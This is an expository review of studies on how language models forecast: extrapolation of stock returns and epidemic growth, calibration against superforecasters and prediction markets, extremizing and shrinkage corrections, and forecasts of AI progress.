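Stock returns tend to reverse slightly over short periods, so a forecaster who extends recent trends is likely to do badly. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to rank the stocks from 1,283 past contests, in each of which people had ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the next week. They gave it 12 weeks of returns for each stock, without names or dates. GPT-4o put more than ten times as much weight on the latest week as on the week before, while people put about three times as much. On a measure that combines the total weight on past returns with how quickly that weight declines for older weeks, GPT-4o scored 38 and people scored 12. However, people also knew other things about the companies, so they had less reason to rely on past returns.

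The model did much the same when Chen and colleagues relabelled the numbers as changes in cash flow. It also extrapolated from price charts, though less strongly, so charts alone probably don't explain the good results of Bini and colleagues. Memory of past markets doesn't seem to cause the extrapolation, because the model put about the same weight on the latest week when the returns came from after its training data ended.

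Chen and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o adjusted its forecasts to how persistent the data were. They simulated 12 months of market returns and asked whether the market would rise or fall over the next six months. If the correlation between one month and the next is 0.9, each extra point of return in the latest month implies about 4.2 extra points in total over the next six, while a correlation of −0.9 implies a total about 0.2 points lower. GPT-4o's weight on the latest month hardly changed, at 6.6 in one case and 5.9 in the other. Twelve months is too short a record to estimate persistence precisely, but a series that jumps up and down every month looks very different from one that drifts.

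### Warnings in the prompt

Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce GPT-4o's error with prompts, using real returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Without added instructions, the weight on the latest month was 9.17. Asking the model to apply a suitable model to the data lowered it to 7.61. They got the lowest weight, 6.21, by summarizing research showing that investors wrongly expect trends to continue and asking whether the recent pattern was likely to reverse. That was about 30% below the original weight. General advice to avoid human biases had little effect.

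Prompting did no better with Qwen3-32B. Gao and colleagues told it that it was "a sophisticated rational investor". This barely changed its forecasts of the simulated series and slightly increased its extrapolation of stock returns. They then added a paragraph that defined extrapolation bias, mentioned base rates and reversion, and told the model to avoid the error. At a persistence of 1, this brought the coefficient closer to zero, from −0.260 to −0.150. The warning helped least at a persistence of 0, where forecasts need the most shrinking because the correct forecast is always the average. There, the coefficient only moved from −0.456 to −0.438.

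### Training on correct forecasts

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples, worked much better. Gao and colleagues used a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, usually less than 1% of the total. Each example paired a history of values with the best possible forecast, calculated from the true persistence. They used about 30,000 examples, from 128 series for each level of persistence, and the training cost a few hundred dollars.

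On series outside the training data, the coefficients shrank to between −0.073 and −0.003, and none differed significantly from zero. The spread of the forecasts for the next period was also close to correct, as the table shows.

The forecasts for two periods ahead improved less. At a persistence of 0 they should all have been 0, but they averaged 6.0, with a standard deviation of 12.1. Errors in these earlier forecasts add noise to the revisions and pull the regression coefficient towards zero, which makes the correction look more complete than it was. The spread of the next-period forecasts is better evidence that the training worked. But the test series came from the same six processes as the training series, so the result does not show that the model learned to shrink forecasts in general.

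Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to forecast monthly returns for companies in the S&P 500. The best possible forecast of these returns is unknown, so they trained the model on the returns that followed, using data from 2001 to 2011, and tested it on data from 2016 to 2024. The table compares the model's forecasts with the actual returns in the test period.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Actual returns |
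|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on last month's return | 0.394 | −0.120 | −0.048 |
| Average monthly return | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Standard deviation | 4.5 points | 2.2 points | 8.9 points |

Before fine-tuning, a stock that had returned 10 points more than another last month got a forecast about 4 points higher, other things being equal. After fine-tuning, it got a forecast about 1 point lower. Actual returns do justify a lower forecast, but this difference is more than twice as large as they justify. The average forecast also became much too optimistic.

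Regressing actual returns on the forecasts gives a kind of calibration slope, which was −0.074 before fine-tuning and 0.136 afterwards. Before fine-tuning, higher forecasts went with slightly lower returns. Afterwards the forecasts were informative but still far too extreme, and the differences between them would need to be shrunk to about a seventh of their size. This may be because the model learned here from real returns, which include luck, whereas in the simulated task it learned from forecasts that were already shrunk.

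### Growth that stops

An epidemic grows exponentially at first but eventually peaks. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested whether language models allow for this. They simulated 50 epidemics in which a public-health intervention later cut transmission. The models were given 60 days of rising case numbers, without being told what the numbers measured, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. For each date, the models gave five percentiles, from the 10th (the value that the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below) to the 90th.

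More capable models were less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between general capability and accuracy across 27 models. Merrill and colleagues measured capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. They measured accuracy with a score that compares the whole forecast with the outcome and has no upper limit on the penalty. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, so they do not include the strongest models of late 2026.

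In a control experiment where series grew by a steady amount and then dropped, the correlation was +0.61, so more capable models did better. The correlation was also positive when the drop was permanent. A sudden drop therefore reverses the usual advantage of stronger models only if the growth before it is accelerating. Merrill and colleagues did not test accelerating growth that continues, where following the trend would presumably make forecasts more accurate.

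They found the same reversal in real data on COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation, but they had chosen these cases because the trend was known to have broken. Their measles data are a fairer test because they cover 1,339 seasons in American states from 1928 to 1962, whether severe or mild. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 16 weeks ahead (−0.42). However, each series began during the rise and ran past the peak, so a forecaster who knew how measles seasons usually go would have expected a fall.

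#### The upper tail

The difference came mostly from the 90th percentile. More capable models set it higher because they extrapolated the growth, while their 10th percentile stayed about as accurate as that of weaker models. When growth stopped, the high values were far from the outcome and received a large scoring penalty.

Most of the 16-week measles forecasts were nevertheless much too low. The outcome should have been below the 90th percentile 90% of the time, but on average across the models it was below only 21% of the time. More capable models came closer to 90%. Merrill and colleagues attribute the poor scores to ordinary seasons, in which cases stayed far below the upper estimate, and describe these seasons as more common. But the 21% figure suggests that such seasons were a minority, and that a few enormous overestimates caused much of the poor scoring.

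The ranking of models therefore depends on the scoring method. Merrill and colleagues scored forecasts about a simulated strategy game in two ways. More capable models did better (+0.50) when scored only on whether each outcome would pass a set threshold, but worse (−0.51) when scored on the whole range of the same forecasts. A benchmark of yes-or-no questions can miss this kind of error because the penalty for each answer is limited.

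Models can also set the top of a forecast range too low. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asked for a range with an 80% chance of containing the next return. The range contained it 69% of the time. Returns were above the range in 19% of cases and below it in 11%, so the model underestimated large gains in particular. Yet its average forecast was 2.0% a month, higher than the 1.4% average of the returns it was given.

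#### Knowing that growth ends

Telling the models what the numbers measured helped in some cases. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date of a COVID-19 series, the correlation between capability and accuracy rose from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the series made no difference for hyperinflation, although models asked directly about the countries and periods identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, wrote that a currency reform might stabilize them but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. Similarly, GPT-4o could state a base rate when asked but did not use it in its forecast about the graduate student "Adam".

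#### Scale and post-training

Capable models differ from weaker ones in many ways, so Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of one model, Llama 3.1. They used a base version and a post-trained version at each of two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Each version continued the same 100 simulated epidemics and 100 steadily growing series. The table shows the average error at 210 days, leaving out the highest and lowest 10% of series.

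| Series | Version | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Base model | 3,100 | 67,000 |
| Epidemic | Assistant | 1.1 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Steady growth | Base model | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Steady growth | Assistant | 7.3 | 5.8 |

The simulated populations had at most a million people, so the largest error far exceeds what any of these epidemics could produce, though the models were not told that the numbers were people. Both scale and post-training made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the larger post-trained model did worst. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. In the median epidemic, it barely changed the smaller model's error but multiplied the larger model's by 34. At 16 days, the four versions were still fairly close.

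The steady series show that post-training had not simply damaged the models' ability to continue a list of numbers. But post-training includes several steps, such as learning to follow instructions and learning from human ratings, and the experiment cannot show which one was responsible.

### First results in the laboratory

Overreaction also appears when a model chooses what to do next. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, had five models plan experiments using seven existing datasets on subjects such as proteins, catalysts and chemical reactions. In each round, a model proposed a batch of candidates and then saw their measured results. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs about which ingredients would turn out best in two ways. A second language model read the first model's written reasoning and assigned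 probabilities, and a separate calculation inferred probabilities from the candidates the first model chose.

The test relies on the fact that a rational forecaster cannot predict the direction of their own next revision, because if they expected their estimate to rise, they would raise it now. If high estimates tend to fall and low ones tend to rise as results come in, the forecaster is overreacting to new data. If estimates instead tend to move further in the direction they already lean, the forecaster is giving too much weight to their earlier view.

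Measurement noise can look like overreaction here, as in the regression used by Gao and colleagues. Suppose a model steadily gives an ingredient a 30% chance of being best, but one reading of its reasoning gives 40%. The next reading will probably be lower, even though the model's belief has not changed. Akke and colleagues corrected for this, and all five models still overreacted on every dataset.

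Beliefs moved most after the first batch of results, and later changes were closer to what a rational agent would make. The beliefs moved further than the reduction in uncertainty justified, though a large first move can be rational because the first data may be the most informative. This error also appeared when Akke and colleagues removed all the chemistry from the prompt and left only unlabelled options, so it does not depend on misleading chemical knowledge.

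The models then chose new candidates that resembled those already tested, even though they mentioned exploration in their written reasoning 92% of the time. When Akke and colleagues removed the record of past results from the prompt, the models explored more widely. In a real laboratory, a lucky first result could therefore lead the models to spend much of the budget on similar experiments.

### The effects of experiments

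Researchers also use language models to predict how people will respond in an experiment. These predictions can get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) had models play the participants in nine published experiments on business decisions, such as ordering stock and setting prices in auctions. The models included GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. They mostly matched the human results in direction and statistical significance, but the spread of their individual answers often differed from the spread among people.

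The spread of answers matters because researchers often express an effect in standard deviations. If a change in the instructions raises people's average answer by 5 points and their answers have a standard deviation of 20, the effect is 0.25. If simulated participants' average rises by the same 5 points but their answers vary only half as much, the effect appears to be 0.5. The simulated effect is also more likely to reach statistical significance, so finding a significant effect in both people and simulated participants is weak evidence that the simulated effect is the right size.

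The spread of a model's answers depends partly on technical settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the temperature could bring the distribution of answers closer to the human one. An effect measured in standard deviations can therefore grow or shrink with a setting unrelated to the experiment. A better check is to compare predicted and actual effects in their original units across many experiments and fit a calibration slope, as with forecasts.

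### Where the error comes from

Gao and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing to extrapolate. Financial journalism and investment forums are full of claims that recent trends will continue, and the people who rate a model's answers during post-training may share that belief. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to justify its market forecasts, it mostly cited recent gains and upward momentum, which fits this account. However, a model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer.

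Other results suggest that the models are not simply copying investors. GPT-4o extrapolated just as strongly when the numbers were labelled as cash flows. It also gave more weight to recent gains than to recent losses, while the human contestants reacted more to losses. A broader tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the prompt would explain more of the evidence, including the results for unlabelled epidemics. Such a tendency would not be surprising, since base models learn by predicting the next piece of text, but no experiment has tested this directly.

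The fine-tuning results do not show where the bias comes from either. Gao and colleagues argue that prompts fail to correct the bias because it is in the model's parameters, and that training works because it changes them. But everything a model does depends on its parameters, and training can remove a bias whatever its source. They also tested only the assistant version of Qwen3-32B, so their results cannot show whether post-training made its overreaction worse. The Llama comparison is much better evidence on that point, though only for accelerating growth.

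Larger models did better in the experiment by Bini and colleagues and worse in the one by Merrill and colleagues. The tasks differ in where the base rate comes from. In the first, 40 values of a stable series show both the average and how quickly the series returns to it, so a model that is better at finding patterns can find the right one. In the second, 60 days of exponential growth contain no sign of a peak, so the better a model fits them, the further it overshoots, unless it uses outside knowledge of how epidemics end.

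## Are AI forecasts of real events too extreme or too cautious?

AI forecasts of real events are now about as accurate as those of the best human forecasters, but studies disagree about the remaining errors. Some find that the forecasts are too close to 50%, and others find that they are too extreme. The same correction formula has improved one set of forecasts and worsened another. Averaging probably explains part of the disagreement. Random noise tends to make a single forecast too extreme, while an average of several forecasts tends to be too close to 50%.

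### How accurate the forecasts are

ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. Its "dataset questions" come from templates and ask, for instance, whether a share price will rise, while its "market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from them, with p-values of about 0.15. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

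Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026 their lead was 1.25 points, with a margin of error that already included zero (*FutureEval Spring Results*). Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking.

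These results describe whole forecasting systems, which often correct the model's own probabilities. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), most winning bots average several forecasts, calibrate the result and limit how extreme it can be. A bot's good calibration is therefore weak evidence that the model inside it weighs evidence well.

Accuracy scores also don't distinguish forecasts that are too extreme from forecasts that are too cautious. Suppose half of a set of events have a 90% chance of happening and the other half have a 10% chance, and two forecasters can tell which are which. One answers 80% and 20%, which is too cautious, and the other answers 100% and 0%, which is too extreme. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.10, while the correct probabilities would score 0.09. A leaderboard would rank the two forecasters equally, although they need opposite corrections.

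### Less certain than the market

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared models with a prediction market. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes live events from the exchange Kalshi. An event can have several yes-or-no markets, such as one for each team in a championship. The price of a contract that pays $1 if the answer is yes serves as the market's probability. Models read the same news and the current prices, then give a probability for each market. The main results cover 23 models, 1,367 events and 72,136 markets.

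For markets that ended in "yes", most models gave probabilities close to the market price but usually below it. Llama 4 Scout stayed cautious even when the price implied near-certainty, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the price more closely. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes gave probabilities above the market price when that price was 50–60%, but it avoided very high probabilities. Yang and colleagues call the models conservative compared with the market, but they did not measure how much weight the models gave to new evidence.

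The comparison leaves out markets that ended in "no", so it cannot show whether the models were hedging. A model that gives eventual winners a probability below the market price may be moving towards 50%, or it may lean towards "no" on everything. The missing markets would separate these explanations. Most of their prices were presumably low, so a hedging model would have forecast above them and a model that leans towards "no" would have forecast below.

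It also can't separate hedging towards 50% from shrinkage towards the base rate. The average event had about 53 markets, and where only one can end in "yes", the base rate is far below 50%. If the price is 90%, a lower forecast is closer to both 50% and the base rate. The two effects move the forecast in opposite directions only when the price is between the base rate and 50%, where hedging raises it and shrinkage lowers it. At a price of 99%, a model also has almost no room to forecast higher than the market.

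The models may not have been wrong to be less certain than the market. Yang and colleagues sorted forecasts into bands and measured the average gap between the stated probability and the share of events that happened. The gap was 0.069 for the market and between 0.041 and 0.067 for the five models they highlight. GPT-5 also had a slightly better Brier score than the market, at 0.184 against 0.187, once they excluded forecasts from the last three hours before an event was decided. The calibration measure ignores the direction of the gaps, so it does not show that the market was too extreme. But it also gives no reason to treat the market price as correct and the models as too cautious.

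### Extremizing the AIA Forecaster

A test that used outcomes instead of prices gives more direct evidence that AI forecasts are too cautious. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of OpenAI's model o3 search the news independently, and each gives a probability. A supervisor model looks into their disagreements, and the system then makes the result more extreme by multiplying its log-odds by √3 (about 1.73).

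This formula turns 70% into about 81% and 90% into about 98%. Alur and colleagues call the method Platt scaling, which usually means fitting the multiplier to past outcomes. They instead took their multiplier, √3, from earlier theoretical work to avoid tuning the system to the benchmark.

On ForecastBench questions from July 2024, a single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182 and the average of ten had 0.1140. Applying the formula to the average improved the score to 0.1076, a larger gain than from averaging. Fitting the formula to a different set of questions gave a smaller gain, with a score of 0.1104.

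The improvement was greatest for forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. The averaged forecasts were therefore too close to 50% on both sides for these questions. If their only fault had been overestimating unlikely events, raising 70% to 81% would not have helped.

Alur and colleagues suspect that models learn to hedge during post-training on human ratings, but they did not test this. Much of the caution may instead come from combining forecasts. The superforecasters' benchmark is the median of many people's forecasts, and it also became more accurate when stretched. The AI system combines several forecasts too. The best multiplier was 1.72 (almost exactly √3) for the superforecasters and 2.27 for the AI system. The AI system's higher multiplier may reflect some extra hedging, although both multipliers were fitted to the questions they were tested on.

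Averaging probabilities pulls them towards 50% because a forecast near 0% or 100% has more room to err towards the middle than towards the extreme. If two runs give 99% and 81%, their average is 90%, but the midpoint of their log-odds corresponds to about 95%. Separate runs may also find different evidence for the same conclusion. Their average is then less confident than the combined evidence would justify, as with the consensus of economic forecasters.

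#### Two forecasts labelled as hedging

Alur and colleagues give two of o3's forecasts as examples of hedging. One was about whether an index of American corporate bonds would have a positive return over the next month. o3 found that this happens in about 61% of months. It started from an estimate of 62%, considered interest rates and thin summer trading, and answered 60%, and the index rose.

That forecast was almost equal to the base rate, as it should be when the other evidence is weak. The formula would have raised it to 67%, which would have improved the score that time. But if the index really rises in 61% of months, making the same change every month would worsen the average Brier score by about 0.003.

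The other question asked whether César Cielo's world record in the 50-metre freestyle would last another month. The record had stood for 14 years, so o3 put the chance that it would survive a typical week above 99%. It allowed for an important competition in Paris and a possible mistaken Wikipedia update, then lowered its answer from 98% to 97%, explicitly to hedge against unknowns. That last step did move the forecast away from the base rate and towards 50%. The formula would have changed it to 99.8%, which may be too high for a month that included the Olympics.

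### The same formula on newer forecasts

The formula made forecasts slightly worse in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a later paper from the same laboratory. GPT-5.1, with web search but no access to prediction markets, answered 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026.

The two papers applied the formula to different things, as the table of Brier scores shows.

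| Forecast | o3, 2024 questions | GPT-5.1, 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 | 0.1517 |
| One run, extremized | not reported | 0.1542 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 | 0.1417 |
| Average of ten runs, extremized | 0.1076 | not reported |

The formula stretched an average of ten runs for o3 but a single run for GPT-5.1. (One passage in the later paper calls the GPT-5.1 input an average, but the score given for it is that of the single run.) The same model could therefore produce both results. Without the two missing scores, they are poor evidence that newer models hedge less than older ones.

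The improvement in score from averaging runs gives an estimate of the noise in a single run. On average, a single run's Brier score is higher than that of a very large average by the variance between runs, and averaging ten runs removes nine-tenths of this excess. By this calculation, GPT-5.1's single forecasts typically differed from their own average by about 11 percentage points, and o3's by about 7. Near 50%, the formula multiplies such differences by about 1.73. If repeated runs average 50% but one gives 60%, the formula changes that 60% to 67%, although moving it back towards 50% would be better.

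The papers also used different models, questions and prompts. The prompt for GPT-5.1 included a warning that the scoring would penalize overconfidence. If the warning had made the model hedge, the formula should have had more to correct.

#### Shrinking the forecasts instead

The later paper tested some corrections in the opposite direction. Multiplying every probability by the same number, slightly below 1, improved GPT-5.1's score to 0.1498. Pulling each forecast towards the average for a group of related questions improved it to 0.1503. One would expect small gains like these from noisy forecasts, but neither correction used the base rate as its target. The first moves every forecast towards zero, while the second uses a group average that is pulled towards 50% because each group includes the question's opposite.

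The related questions can be more useful for separating hedging from shrinkage. For each original question, GPT-5.1 also forecast the opposite event, and for 369 questions it forecast a complete set of alternatives, exactly one of which had to happen. The probabilities in each group should add up to 100%. For opposites, the average squared error in the total was 0.047 with single runs and 0.011 with averages of ten runs, so most of it was noise. For complete sets, averaging reduced the error only from 0.224 to 0.176, which left the totals typically about 42 percentage points away from 100%.

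Hedging towards 50% would produce this pattern. If five outcomes have correct probabilities of 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10%, halving the log-odds changes the 60% to 55% and each 10% to 25%, for a total of 155%. The probabilities of an event and its opposite still add up to 100%, because they move by equal amounts in opposite directions. Neglecting the base rate could have the same effect. Shrinking towards base rates would not, because the base rates of a complete set of outcomes add up to 100%.

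The paper reports the size of these errors but not their direction. However, multiplying every probability by a number below 1 reduced the error for complete sets by 20%, which suggests that the probabilities in a set usually added up to more than 100%. GPT-5.1's forecasts may have been too noisy to push individually toward 0% or 100%, but still too high for unlikely outcomes after averaging.

#### When a model combines the forecasts

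Asking a model to combine the runs can bring back the noise that averaging removes. Alur and colleagues had a model read ten forecasts and their reasoning, then write its own forecast. The score was 0.1168, worse than the simple average's 0.1140. When a model had to choose the best of the ten, the score was 0.1191. They concluded from the written reasoning that models give outliers too much weight. This is non-regressive, because the forecast furthest from the others is probably the noisiest.

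A supervisor that searched for facts to settle disagreements did better, at 0.1125. It replaced the average only when it was highly confident in the change. This advantage may not carry over to other systems. In preliminary tests for *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, a supervisor of this kind, which saw the reasoning but not the probabilities, did worse than the simple average.

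### Overconfidence

Other evidence suggests that AI forecasts are too extreme. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models 464 Metaculus questions about events in the second half of 2024, along with summaries of recent news. Each model answered each question five times, and Lu scored the median and the mean of those answers. The most accurate model, o3, had a Brier score of 0.135 for its median forecasts.

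GPT-4o mini had a Brier score of 0.274, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always answering 50%. Its forecasts must have been far too extreme, because moving them all more than halfway toward 50% would have given the best score. If every forecast's distance from 50% is multiplied by the same fraction, the Brier score is a parabola in that fraction. For GPT-4o mini, the parabola is at 0.25 when the fraction is 0 and at 0.274 when it is 1, so its lowest point must be at a fraction below one half. The other 11 models scored below 0.25, so this argument does not apply to them.

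Lu found that models were overconfident at high probabilities, meaning the events happened less often than the models predicted. This could be non-regression, but it could also be a general lean towards "yes". Low probabilities would help to tell the two apart, because events that a model puts at 10% should happen more than 10% of the time if its forecasts are too extreme, and less than 10% if it leans towards "yes".

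Some models went from too extreme to too cautious when the prompt asked for a story. Lu had them write a script in which two well-known forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, discuss the event on the day of its outcome. Lu also told the models that these forecasters are never wrong, so the greater caution is surprising. The stories made forecasts less accurate too, and o3's score worsened from 0.135 to 0.199. The wording of a prompt can evidently affect whether a model is too extreme or too cautious, so a multiplier fitted to one prompt may be wrong for another.

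Whether forecasts are too extreme or too cautious can also depend on where the questions come from. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that the direction of miscalibration differs between the sources of ForecastBench's questions. A single multiplier cannot correct errors in both directions, and Platt scaling brought no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Preliminary results for Kimi K2.5 showed small gains on questions without a market price. Ordinary Platt scaling added 1.48 points on a 100-point accuracy scale, and a version with a separate adjustment for each source added 1.80. The separate adjustment shifts every forecast from a source up or down, like correcting a mistaken base rate.

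The same paper tested whether averages of several runs should move towards 50%. The size of the adjustment was chosen to work best on other questions, and it came out as zero. By this test, the averages were not too extreme. The test could not show whether they were too cautious, because it did not allow adjustments away from 50%.

### A run of sanctions acts

Unbroken runs of events are hard to forecast because the record seems to support a probability close to 100%. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, describes a 95% forecast that a run of EU sanctions acts would continue. Whether 95% is too high depends on how long the run is and how often similar runs continue.

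Suppose, with invented numbers, that the EU had passed such an act in each of the last ten periods, and that comparable bodies pass one in 60% of periods. The run is a score of 100%, and the shrinkage formula moves it towards the average of 60%. Suppose also that the base rate deserves as much weight as five periods of direct evidence. The reliability of the run is then 10/(10 + 5), or about 0.67, and the forecast is:

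60% + 0.67 × (100% − 60%) ≈ 87%

On these assumptions, the run would have to last 35 periods to justify a forecast of 95%. Specific evidence could also justify it, such as a draft act that governments had already agreed to. The ten previous acts are not a reason to go above 87%, because that figure already accounts for them.

The two diagnoses of AI forecasts lead to opposite corrections. Someone who believes that models hedge would apply the √3 formula and raise 95% to 99.4%, while someone who believes that they neglect base rates would lower it to about 87%. One outcome can't show which correction is right, because another act is the most likely result on either view. Distinguishing an 87% chance from a 95% chance would take dozens of similar forecasts, and the answer would also depend on the choice of reference class.

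### Departing from the market price

Researchers can use a market price to test how forecasters treat a strong prior without choosing a reference class, because traders have already accounted for the base rate and much of the news. A forecaster who sees the price can match its accuracy by copying it, and should depart from it only as far as additional information justifies.

Most entrants on ForecastBench have departed too far. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's market questions, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. The shrinkage formula gives a sense of how large the error is, with the price in place of the average:

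prediction = price + r × (forecast − price)

Setting r to 0 copies the price, and setting it to 1 keeps the forecast. The Brier score is again a parabola in r, so if the forecast scored worse than the price, the best r was below one half. Each of those 442 forecasters would therefore have scored best by cutting its departures from the price by more than half. A forecaster with the same score as the price, but different forecasts, should have cut its departures by exactly half. This result concerns the questions that happened to be asked, so some of the 442 may have been unlucky.

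Giving the price too little weight resembles base-rate neglect, whereas on the textbook problems, models from 2026 gave a stated base rate almost exactly the right weight. But the count of losing forecasters does not show why they lost. A model can depart from the price by moving from 30% to 60% after reading a striking article, or by hedging from 3% to 10%. Random noise between runs also adds to the departures. Separating these causes would require checking whether the departures usually went towards 50% or in the direction of the latest news.

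Some models' forecasts barely differ from market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market's. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the dispute, but it is right that a system can score well on market questions by following prices, with little judgement of its own. Such a system gives a strong prior its due weight, but its score does not show how it would forecast without one.

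Forecasts that are less accurate than the market price can still contain useful information. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 questions from actively traded markets, where its Brier score of 0.126 was worse than the market's 0.111. A combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone. In the formula, the best r was above 0 but below one half. On ForecastBench's market questions from 2024, the same system scored 0.075, better than the prices' 0.096, so a market price is not always a strong prior.

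*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* extends the comparison to questions without a market price. Its baseline, which uses no language model, copies the price for market questions and gives the base rate for each type of dataset question. The table shows how far four AI systems scored above or below this baseline on the paper's 100-point accuracy scale, where always answering 50% earns 50 points. The figures for Cassi's market questions are simple differences between averages, while the others compare the system and the baseline on the same questions.

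| System | Market questions | Dataset questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 81.5 | 58.3 |
| The paper's own system | +2.3 | +4.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.9 | +4.7 |
| Cassi | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Foresight-32B | −0.6 | −2.3 |

Of these differences, only the gains on dataset questions by the paper's own system and by Grok 4.20 are clearly larger than chance. Base rates alone scored little better than a constant 50% on those questions, so the systems had much more room to improve by looking up recent data. On market questions, all four systems saw the market price, and the prior was already accurate. With at most 200 market questions, the test could also have missed a modest gain or loss.

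## How well do AI forecasts of AI progress and AI risk weigh the past?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated recent AI progress, partly because they expected it to slow back towards its earlier rate. People made most of these forecasts, and there is less evidence about AI forecasters. Language models also supply numbers for AI risk estimates. Their probabilities are close to those of human experts, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, can be far lower or somewhat higher, depending on the model. Nobody can yet check these estimates against real outcomes.

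### Which past to compare with

The shrinkage formula requires a group average to shrink towards. An unprecedented event belongs to no obvious group, so the forecaster has to choose one, and that choice can affect the forecast more than all the other evidence.

The base rate for solving the Millennium Prize Problems depends on when the count starts. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, and over the next 25 years mathematicians solved one. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a panel of experts and superforecasters when AI would solve another, or substantially help to. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer suggests a base rate of one solution every 25 years, or about 4% a year. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster, objects that the problems are much older than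 the prize. On average they have existed for about 100 years, and mathematicians have solved one, which gives about 1% a year.

Both figures describe people working mostly without AI. A forecaster who looked instead at how quickly AI systems have mastered other hard mathematics would expect a solution much sooner. Mayland did not know how far to trust that comparison, since test questions do not demand years of thought. He gave the most weight to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland put the chance of a solution by 2030 at 40%, while the panel's experts and superforecasters both had medians of about 20%.

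Shrinking a forecast towards the historical rate is also a mistake if the process has sped up. Suppose a score rose by 10 points a year for several years and then by 20 points last year. If the jump was luck, the best forecast of next year's rise is close to 10 points. If a lasting change doubled the rate, the best forecast is 20 points, and any shrinkage makes it worse.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI, recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend in AI progress that began in 2024 would continue or revert to the mean. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between these outcomes, but progress stayed on the faster trend.

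A halfway forecast can be reasonable. If 10 and 20 are equally likely, 15 has the smallest expected squared error, even though it is sure to be wrong by 5. It would be a mistake to keep forecasting 15 after several more years at 20. Todd says that he had corrected for the faster trend by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate after that.

Even the "usual pace" depends on the scale. Todd had not fully appreciated that on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Two people who see a score rise from 2% to 4% in a year can both believe they are extending the historical rate and still make different forecasts. One who expects another 2 points a year will forecast 10% three years later, while one who expects the score to keep doubling will forecast 32%.

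### A 5% chance of a Millennium Problem

The best-known miss is a forecast from the summer of 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that "top human and AI superforecasters" gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. It does not name the forecasters or quote the question, so it is unclear which AI systems took part and what would have counted as a solution.

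On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the problem of whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always have smooth solutions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result as a solution. The agents found a case where the equations do not have smooth solutions, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches until the solution "blows up". Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that OpenAI checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that AI-assisted work had solved several of the Millennium Prize problems by December.

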